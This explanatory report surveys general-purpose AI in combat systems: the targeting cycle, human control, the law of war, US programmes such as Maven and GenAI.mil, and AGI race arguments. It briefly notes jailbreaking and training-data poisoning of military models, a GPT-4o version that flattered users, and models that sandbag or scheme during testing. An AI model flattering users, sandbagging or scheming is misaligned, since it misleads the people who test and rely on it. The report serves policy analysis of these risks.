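# General-purpose AI in combat systems and the safeguards proposed before deployment

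## What it would mean to put a general-purpose AI into a combat system

A combat system is the combination of weapons, sensors, software and command links that an armed force uses to find, choose and attack targets. Computers have been part of such systems for decades, mostly doing narrow jobs such as steering missiles or sorting radar echoes. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can do many different tasks because a company has trained it on a very broad body of text, images and computer code. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Armed forces already use such models for analysis and planning. Whether these models, or more capable successors, could also help select and attack targets is a separate question, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about what safeguards should be in place before anyone tries.

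### Narrow software and general-purpose models

The seeker in a heat-seeking missile has one job, which is to measure infrared light, lock on to a source that fits its settings, and send corrections to the fins. An image classifier is a little more flexible. Its developers choose a fixed set of labels ("tank", "truck", "bus") and train the software on thousands of labelled pictures. The software then gives each new picture one of those labels and a score. Both systems can fail badly, as when a flare draws off the seeker or a poor camera angle makes the classifier label a bus as a truck. But an engineer can list every kind of output beforehand and plan tests around that list.

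Nobody can write a complete list of the tasks a general-purpose model can do. The same model can summarise an intelligence report, translate an intercepted call, describe a photograph and write a program, and its user asks for each of these in ordinary language. Developers also connect models to tools. The model outputs a command, such as a database search or a message to another machine, other software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. A model that works through a long task in this way is usually called an agent, and what it can do depends as much on the tools it is connected to as on the model itself.

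Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes what these abilities might add to a weapon. A classifier identifies objects, but a model trained on text and images together can also relate them to one another. If a robot's camera shows people running towards something, for example, the model can generate possible explanations. Boulanin thinks this could help a weapon distinguish fighters from civilians, and from soldiers who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender. A model could also make it easier to give orders, since it can turn a spoken instruction into code that a machine executes. Older speech recognition was too unreliable for anything beyond simple commands. Lastly, designers of autonomous machines have always had to foresee the situations a machine would meet, and machines performed poorly or failed in situations their designers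 had not foreseen. A general-purpose model has general knowledge to draw on, and could simulate several courses of action before choosing one.

Each gain brings its own risk. The model may misinterpret an order and send a weapon into territory it was supposed to stay out of. A machine that plans for itself may set intermediate goals that its commander never intended. An enemy may also tamper with it, either by poisoning the training data (easier when much of the data comes from the open internet) or by "jailbreaking" it with inputs crafted to get past its restrictions. Testing catches only some of these problems. Boulanin points out that tests cannot cover every situation a deployed system might encounter, that no formal method exists for establishing how reliable these models are, and that even their developers often struggle to explain a given output. What he wrote in April 2025 about how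 often models make mistakes is probably out of date, but his point about testing still holds, because a model that can do more things also has more behaviour to test.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a further step, a hypothetical or disputed level of AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. No agreed test for it exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Test scores do not settle the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software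 that preserved its reasoning between requests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has named continuous learning, memory and consistency among the things still missing. A law or contract that applies only to "AGI" therefore has to define the term, or nobody will be able to tell when it applies.

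### How capable the models are in late 2026

The most cited measure of present AI ability is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, citing the technology publication The Information: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

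Those numbers are remarkable, but they are based on success in only half of all attempts, which is far below what anyone would accept in a weapon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR's update also included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

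Figures from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of infrastructure code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap between minutes and a work week comes from the stricter success rate, and part from a company's own specialists doing familiar work faster than the people who set METR's times. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's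 standard for an employee.

For a combat system, the spread across tasks probably matters more than the average, because a good score on one kind of task is weak evidence of performance on another. None of these figures comes from work in which an opponent jams the sensors and sets out decoys.

### One attack, from detection to strike

Military doctrines divide an attack into stages. The names vary, but the stages are roughly find, identify, decide, engage and assess. Suppose a surveillance drone is circling over a road outside a town. Software flags a moving vehicle in the video (find). A classifier labels it a truck, and analysts combine the label with radio intercepts and the previous day's images and conclude that the truck is carrying ammunition (identify). A general-purpose model could do much of this analysis and write up the conclusion. A commander then considers whether the truck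 is a lawful target, who is near it, which weapon to use and whether to strike at all (decide). Someone launches a missile, and its seeker steers it to the truck (engage). Afterwards, the camera passes over again to show what the missile hit, which informs the decision whether to strike again (assess).

In this example, software advises at the find, identify and assess stages by producing information that people act on. At the engage stage software itself acts, because the seeker corrects the missile's course without human input. Few people object to that, since a person has already chosen this truck. The debate is about the decide stage and what happens when software takes an attack through it.

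A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions, which a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. As the Turkish broadcaster A News explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. An autonomous weapon need not involve AI, because the definition depends on what the weapon does. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since around 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, within criteria the crew sets, because a person would react too slowly. A remotely flown drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks the target and fires, however advanced its electronics.

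People in this field describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving the attack or watching to stop it.

General-purpose models make these lines easy to cross. Imagine that a model produces the words "engage vehicle 3". If they appear on an officer's screen, the model is part of a decision-support system. If the same words go to software that controls a launcher, it is part of an autonomous weapon system, and an engineer can make that change without touching the model. The human role can also shrink while the diagram stays the same. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each of two hundred recommended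 targets is in the loop, but has little human control in the sense that matters for safeguards, namely an effective ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force. Boulanin expects general-purpose models to add to this pressure, because faster operations leave commanders less time to decide and more reason to lean on the machine. (US policy, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.)

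### The law of war

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, come up in almost every argument about these weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to attack only fighters and military objects. In the example, the truck must actually be a military one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A load of ammunition might justify some risk to a nearby house, but probably would not justify hitting the truck as it passes a full market. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, which includes calling off the attack if the truck turns out to be carrying flour.

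States set out these rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the three basic principles as binding. A News notes that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that states disagree about whether further rules are needed. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Proportionality is the hardest case because it involves comparing two things that have no common unit. A general-purpose model could write a fluent paragraph making the comparison, but the fluency would not show whether a commander should rely on it.

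People remain responsible for a weapon's use. Drawing on earlier work from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin writes that they must be able to foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law, operate it in keeping with the rules on conducting hostilities, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. All of this is harder with a model whose outputs its developers cannot fully explain, though he notes that the difficulty exists for any weapon that relies on machine learning for its critical functions.

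Article 36 of the same protocol is the one rule that applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds the parties to the protocol, which include Russia and China but not the United States, Israel or India. The Department of Defense reviews the legality of new weapons under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 adds a separate review for autonomous ones.

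If a general-purpose model helps a weapon select its targets, Article 36 would almost certainly cover it as part of the weapon. The article would not cover a model that only drafts supply orders. One state might treat a model that recommends targets to an officer as a new means or method of warfare, while another might treat it as office software. The article also leaves the review procedure to each state, with no outside inspector and no duty to publish the result. It has no clause on software updates, although a developer may replace a model several times a year.

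### Restrictive policy and progressive regulation

Most proposals to go beyond existing law take one of two approaches. One is a restrictive policy, which prohibits a particular use of a technology through a ban, a moratorium or an exclusion. Boulanin accepts that a pause could be reasonable until there are proper methods for evaluating general-purpose AI models, but he expects the major military powers to reject one, and to doubt each other's word even if they agreed to it.

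Progressive regulation starts with light rules and tightens them in stages as capability, evidence or risk grows. An armed force might ask only for test results while a model sorts images for analysts, then require an outside review and a short list of allowed target types before the model's output can reach a weapon.

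## How general-purpose models are entering military systems

A general-purpose model can enter a combat system in four ways. It can summarise intelligence and draft plans for a headquarters, nominate or rank targets, turn a commander's words into orders for drones, or run on the weapon itself. All four are technically possible today, at least in crude form, but they get harder in roughly that order because the computer gets smaller, the radio link gets less dependable and people have less time to catch a mistake. US forces use models for summaries and drafts every day. No public evidence shows a general-purpose model choosing and attacking targets unaided in any country, although one company has staged a demonstration that came fairly close.

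### The "AI-first" memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), launched seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. GenAI.mil gives leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the military's term for the stages of an attack). The other four cover simulation, faster use of technical intelligence in weapons, deterrence and office work.

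Agent Network matters most for combat systems. The term "decision support" implies that people would still decide, but in the unclassified part of the memo, Hegseth did not specify which steps of an attack an agent may carry out.

Hegseth's memo says he wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He named testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what a model does and what people intend it to do). New contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", which rules out usage limits stricter than the law.

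The 30-day rule has merit. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every few months, a force that takes two years to approve a model will go to war with one much weaker than its enemy can buy. But each new model needs its own testing, and a month is very little time for that.

### Summarising intelligence and drafting plans

A language model's training data doesn't include recent documents such as yesterday's patrol report, so these have to be supplied separately. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Drafting a plan works the same way with more steps. An agent looks up the available units, the terrain and the commander's stated aim, fills in a standard planning format and passes the draft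 to a staff officer. The model runs in a data centre, so it can be very large, but it needs a steady network connection. A minute's delay does no harm, and neither does a mistake if the officer catches it.

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified information. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users liked it for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted it could do much more. Some also disliked that it checked answers against stored Google search results by default, because bad web pages could contaminate military work.

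Use has grown anyway. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that 1.7 million people in the department had used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day, and that staff had built 100,000 agents on it. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from a senior official that same week. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the officials were counting different things. As for the 30-day target, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported that the department announced its ChatGPT partnership in February, but according to Harper, it did not announce that ChatGPT was on the platform until August.

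Most of the evidence that this saves time comes from the people who build the tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's task force on generative AI. He said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another tool cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Those gains are plausible for paperwork, but he gave no error rates.

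On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI from seven companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection) on the separate networks that classified work requires. It added Oracle within hours. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the approval covers secret data and the most highly classified systems. It also reports that some companies had yet to settle contract details and that the department gave no start date or price. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over its limits on military use (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

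One official purpose of the agreements was to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", which could cover anything from a weather summary to a target list. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator and an opponent of the war in Iran, objected in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails against misuse. Without the contract terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the models are allowed to help select targets.

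Officials say computing power is one of their biggest obstacles. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told a conference in September that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the department has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres and also wants computers in shipping containers near the front.

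A summary can also leave out an important report, which is harder to notice than an invented sentence. An officer can check an invented sentence by opening the document it supposedly came from, but finding an omission requires reading the rest of the source material. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports an official claim that Maven, the military's main data platform, processes about six million pages of text a day.

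### Nominating and ranking targets

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops, is the best-documented US example of software that nominates targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer vision software draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another program, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, then proposes a weapon for each target.

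None of that requires a general-purpose model. The vision software is similar to the classifier that labels trucks and buses. A language model could handle the written work, such as reading intercepts about a building, drafting the case for striking it, and reordering a target list when a commander types that air defences now come first.

Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Maven's toolkit. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) says, without giving a source, that OpenAI has since replaced Anthropic there. Neither report shows how much a language model contributes to any one target nomination. Maven is therefore good evidence that software nominates targets on a large scale, but weak evidence that a general-purpose model does so.

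If the officials' figures are accurate, the scale is striking. Terrill reports more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, it would need about 20 minutes to produce an average day's strikes. Checking and approving the targets, and arranging aircraft and munitions, takes longer. The number of targets struck does not show how many the software had identified correctly.

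Tom's Hardware also reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war using roughly 20 people. If those 20 people vetted 1,000 recommendations an hour, which nobody claims they do, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, probably too little for real human control.

A model used this way can still run in a data centre or on a server at headquarters, since an answer within a minute is usually soon enough. Reliability is harder to achieve than speed. Engineers can calibrate a classifier by adjusting its scores until about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 are labelled correctly. There is no such guarantee when a language model writes "high confidence", and it may rank the same five buildings differently if someone rewords the question. Checking its rankings would also require knowing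 what each building was, and after a strike there may be nobody on the ground to find out.

Access to Maven is widening. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps unit, including the reserves. Most users probably never pick a target. Marines, for example, now file routine situation reports through Maven.

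### Turning a commander's words into orders for drones

A military drone normally needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Department of Defense hopes to reduce the number of operators needed with an "orchestrator", software that turns plain English into commands a machine can execute.

Suppose an officer says, "Send two drones to watch the bridge until dark, and stay out of the town." Speech recognition converts the order to text, and a language model turns the text into a structured command with separate fields for the vehicles, the place, the time limit and the forbidden area. Ordinary planning software checks the command against the map and the drones' remaining battery, works out routes, and sends each drone a list of points for its autopilot to follow.

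In this arrangement, the language model translates an officer's orders into commands for planning software and does no steering itself. It can run on a server in a command vehicle and take a few seconds to respond, and the radio only has to carry short messages. The main weakness is mistranslation. "The bridge" may match two bridges on the map, and a model may pick one without prompting the officer to clarify. Designers can reduce the danger by showing the officer the planned route before anything moves. They can also make the planning software reject any command to move outside a fixed area or to release a weapon without separate approval, a check that works however strange the model's output is.

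In January 2026 the department's Defense Innovation Unit, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a special-operations body, offered $100 million in prizes for such software. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the aim as translating a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the group, told Defense One (2026) that people should command drones as they command troops, in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

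A Pentagon contest for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms was to run for six months in five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* lists two of Elon Musk's companies among the entrants. *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also involved, working with two defence firms and only converting voice commands, though this source provides limited evidence.

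On 19 November the department announced that the orchestrator program had advanced and that industry had come together to develop and demonstrate software for it. In the announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a senior sailor on the program praises software that cuts operators' workload. This is an official claim about the software's purpose, and no public results show which language models took part or how often they misread an order. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that true military swarming, in which many drones coordinate with one another, remains largely unproven in combat.

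The sailor, Senior Chief Max Strasiser, also helps to run Project Agincourt, the interim step towards an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer will lead the command, which needs legislation from Congress and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Its job will be to buy drones and robots quickly and spread them across the armed forces. In a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth said that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had made low-cost precision strikes possible. The remark is rhetoric, not evidence that a general-purpose model guides any of these weapons. The command matters more as a future customer, with its own budget and, according to Ryan in *Project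 Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, its own acquisition powers and career paths.

The closest thing to a public demonstration of a language model directing an attack came from Scout AI, a start-up. Wired reported in February 2026 that the company had shown its system at a military base in California. Someone gave a written order to destroy a blue truck near an airfield. A large language model broke the order into tasks and passed them to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones, and the drones found the truck and blew it up. The company ran the demonstration itself on a prepared site, and the truck was not defended or hidden among other trucks. A person had chosen the target, but models handled every step between the order and the explosion.

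### Running a model on the weapon itself

The main reason to put a model on a weapon is jamming. Small attack drones send video and receive steering commands by radio, so an enemy who jams those frequencies cuts the pilot off from the drone. One way around this is to connect the pilot and drone by cable. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) describes a Ukrainian-designed drone that unspools up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre behind it and scored 99.3 out of 100 in a Pentagon contest, more than 11 points ahead of its nearest rival. The cable lets a person control the drone until the last second. The other way is to let the drone finish the attack by itself, which requires onboard software.

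Drone makers sell narrow systems for guiding a drone that has lost contact with its operator. Neros says its Archer AI drone can "fly itself to an operator-selected target" after losing contact, and the Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the company, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). In this kind of guidance, the pilot marks an object in the camera image, and tracking software keeps it centred as the drone closes in. Perennial Autonomy, another winner in the Pentagon's competition, claims "precise, autonomous engagement", which does not make clear who chose the target.

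The main obstacle to fitting a general-purpose model into the same space is memory. A model needs memory equal to its number of parameters (the numerical values set during training) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At the common two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes, which requires a rack of expensive processors. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes, which is still too much for a small onboard computer with, say, 8 gigabytes.

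Engineers can shrink a model in several ways. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, and at half a byte each the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. All three methods tend to make the model somewhat less capable, and the loss may appear mainly in unusual situations, where a general-purpose model was supposed to be better than a classifier. The smaller model also needs its own tests, because the large model's good results do not apply to it.

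Speed is the next limit. A computer running a standard model has to read all the model's parameters from memory for each word or piece of a word it produces, so its top speed is roughly the memory's reading rate divided by the model's size. A small computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 25 word-pieces a second with the 4-gigabyte model. An answer of 50 pieces would then take at least two seconds, plus the time to process the camera image, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 50 metres in two seconds. Tracking software has to correct the course many times a second, so a plausible design would leave the steering to narrow software and call on the language model only every few seconds, for questions such as whether the people beside the vehicle look like soldiers.

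Price also makes it harder to put a general-purpose model on a small drone. The Pentagon wants to pay about $5,000 for each drone and eventually closer to $2,000, according to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones*. That has to cover the motors, camera, battery and warhead, which probably leaves little for a processor that will be destroyed in the drone's first attack. A large aircraft or an uncrewed ship has more room, power and budget, so a general-purpose model is likelier to appear there first. These limits are not permanent, because small models keep improving and chips keep getting cheaper. A safeguard that relies on the model not fitting on a drone would soon stop working.

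### China, Israel, Ukraine and Russia

The best evidence for China is credible reporting about research and procurement. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT by adapting a model that Meta publishes for anyone to download. In October 2025 Reuters described procurement notices, patents and papers involving models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including work on planning and drones. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. Tenders and patents are a fair guide to what an armed force wants, but they do not establish what it has in service.

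The strongest evidence of language models being used close to targeting comes from Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the military transcribed and translated intercepted calls and messages, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. A translation error at that stage can put the wrong person on a list. The better-known Lavender system used machine learning for a single purpose and was not a general-purpose model. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The military denied that Lavender was a list of confirmed targets and said that analysts had to check each one independently.

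Ukraine and Russia have more experience with drones than anyone else, and Reuters cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. The AI known to be on these drones is mostly narrow AI that tracks targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units used software from the company Swarmer that let small groups of drones coordinate which would strike and when, after people had set the target.

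Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer with an Nvidia processor. As Russia's enemy, Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate, though the service also published details of the drone's components. If the claim is right, Russia has fielded an autonomous weapon system that relies on image recognition and does not need a general-purpose model.

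## The concern about military AGI and the US law that responds to it

Armed forces today mostly use general-purpose models to summarise, translate and draft text. Critics worry more that in the next few years armed forces might use much more capable models, or even AGI, in attacks before anyone knows how to test or restrain them. The US Congress responded in December 2025 with Section 1535 of its annual defence act, which orders senior Pentagon officials to study AGI and report by 31 January 2027 but does not prohibit anything. Whether a study is enough depends on how far the critics' concerns are justified.

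### The argument and the evidence for it

The worry rests on an argument with five steps:

1. Rival states expect more capable AI to give them a military advantage.
2. Each state fears falling behind more than it fears fielding a flawed system.
3. Safeguards take time, which gives each state a reason to cut them short.
4. New capabilities therefore arrive before the rules and tests for them exist.
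5. Once commanders have delegated authority to a machine, they find it hard to take back.

If all five hold, a state could end up relying in combat on a model that nobody has tested properly, even though no leader wanted that. The same argument applies to a race to field any better model, but AGI raises the stakes because states expect to gain more from it.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sets out much of this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The collection comes from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Brundage expects the disadvantages of delay to "grow intolerable" for armed forces as their rivals automate.

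American leaders expect AI to bring a military advantage. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told a hearing in May 2026 that AI is "actually a race", like the nuclear race, and that she understood China to be 6 to 12 months behind. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said at the same hearing that American troops would "pay the price in combat" if the country lost its technological lead (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

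There is also good evidence that they fear delay more than error. Hegseth wrote this in his January memo. In June, President Trump gave the department 120 days to update its buying process for the "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models", according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of the annual defence act. Chris Manning, an Army research official, told the May hearing that one principle of a new Army innovation programme is that "speed is more important than perfection". But he was talking about prototypes that developers refine with soldiers in the field, and such quick trials can expose flaws early.

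Much less is public about what Chinese leaders expect or fear. China's military tenders and patents show interest in AI, but they don't show that Beijing expects AGI to win wars. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth asking, among other things, how China views the opportunities and risks of AGI and whether its leaders are aiming for AI that rapidly improves itself (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). His questions suggest that even Congress lacks clear answers. For China, then, the first two steps are mostly conjecture.

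Safeguards take time, and the best evidence on whether competition makes people skimp on them comes from companies. Brundage notes that by 2025 AI developers were reporting outside tests that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. He concedes that better testing methods might explain part of the change, but developers kept releasing models with known kinds of fault. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Armed forces may behave differently, because their own members can die when equipment fails and because they have long traditions of testing.

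The claim that capability arrives before rules and tests has the strongest support, at least in the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Section 1533 of the same act orders a common method for assessing the department's AI models, but the method isn't due until June 2027 and the first full round of assessments isn't due until January 2028. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Individual programmes can run their own tests in the meantime.

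The last step, that delegated authority is hard to take back, is mostly conjecture, but it is plausible. A headquarters that has replaced most of its targeting staff with software can no longer do the work manually. And if an enemy's machines react in seconds, a force that returns to human approval may lose every exchange. The department can drop a particular model, as it reportedly did with Claude in Maven, but replacing it with another company's model does not return authority to people.

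In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped send US share prices plunging and back up again within about half an hour. Brundage fears a similar "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides respond to each other and cause serious harm before any leader can intervene. After the crash, American regulators restored some human control by introducing rules that pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. They could do this because one regulator oversaw all the exchanges, but nobody has that power over two hostile armed forces.

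One of Brundage's predictions looks too early. He wrote that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks in one kind of infrastructure coding. Slower progress would leave more time for tests and rules, so this weakens his argument but does not refute it.

### How much of an advantage AGI would give

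Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that people overestimate the military advantage AGI would bring. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. Similarly, the best rock-paper-scissors player in the world would win only about a third of rounds against someone who chooses at random. His historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan depended on a deception that worked, but if French and British generals had recognised the main attack through the Ardennes sooner, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

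Greater speed wouldn't be decisive either. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to better jamming and to nets over roads and positions. Any machine that gives one side a large edge becomes the other side's most urgent target, and modern firepower is so heavy that few machines survive for long. An army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and sensors, so its factories would limit how much the AGI could do. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of speed will be available well before AGI, which reduces the advantage of developing it first. A battlefield victory may not bring the political result a state wants, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

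James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, argues that AGI would not enable a reliable "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its launch systems off outside networks. Since a single surviving missile could destroy a city, a rational leader wouldn't attempt one. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

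Dumbacher (2025) writes in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI would be an information technology and would have a military effect only after someone integrated it with hardware such as a fighter jet. That takes years of engineering and training. Testing would also have to deal with models that "sandbag" (deliberately perform badly in a test) or scheme. Even Brundage accepts that procurement rules, aversion to risk and a strong preference for human control may slow adoption. Hegseth's memo, however, aims to remove these sources of delay.

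The objections make a sudden, war-winning lead look unlikely, at least between nuclear powers. They weaken the argument about safeguards less, because belief in a large advantage is enough to cause a race. Weisiger himself says that military AI will be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how soon it will have an impact. Another contributor to the RAND collection, Karl Mueller, also thinks stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may still attack first. Judging by the May hearing, some people in Washington already believe the advantage would be large.

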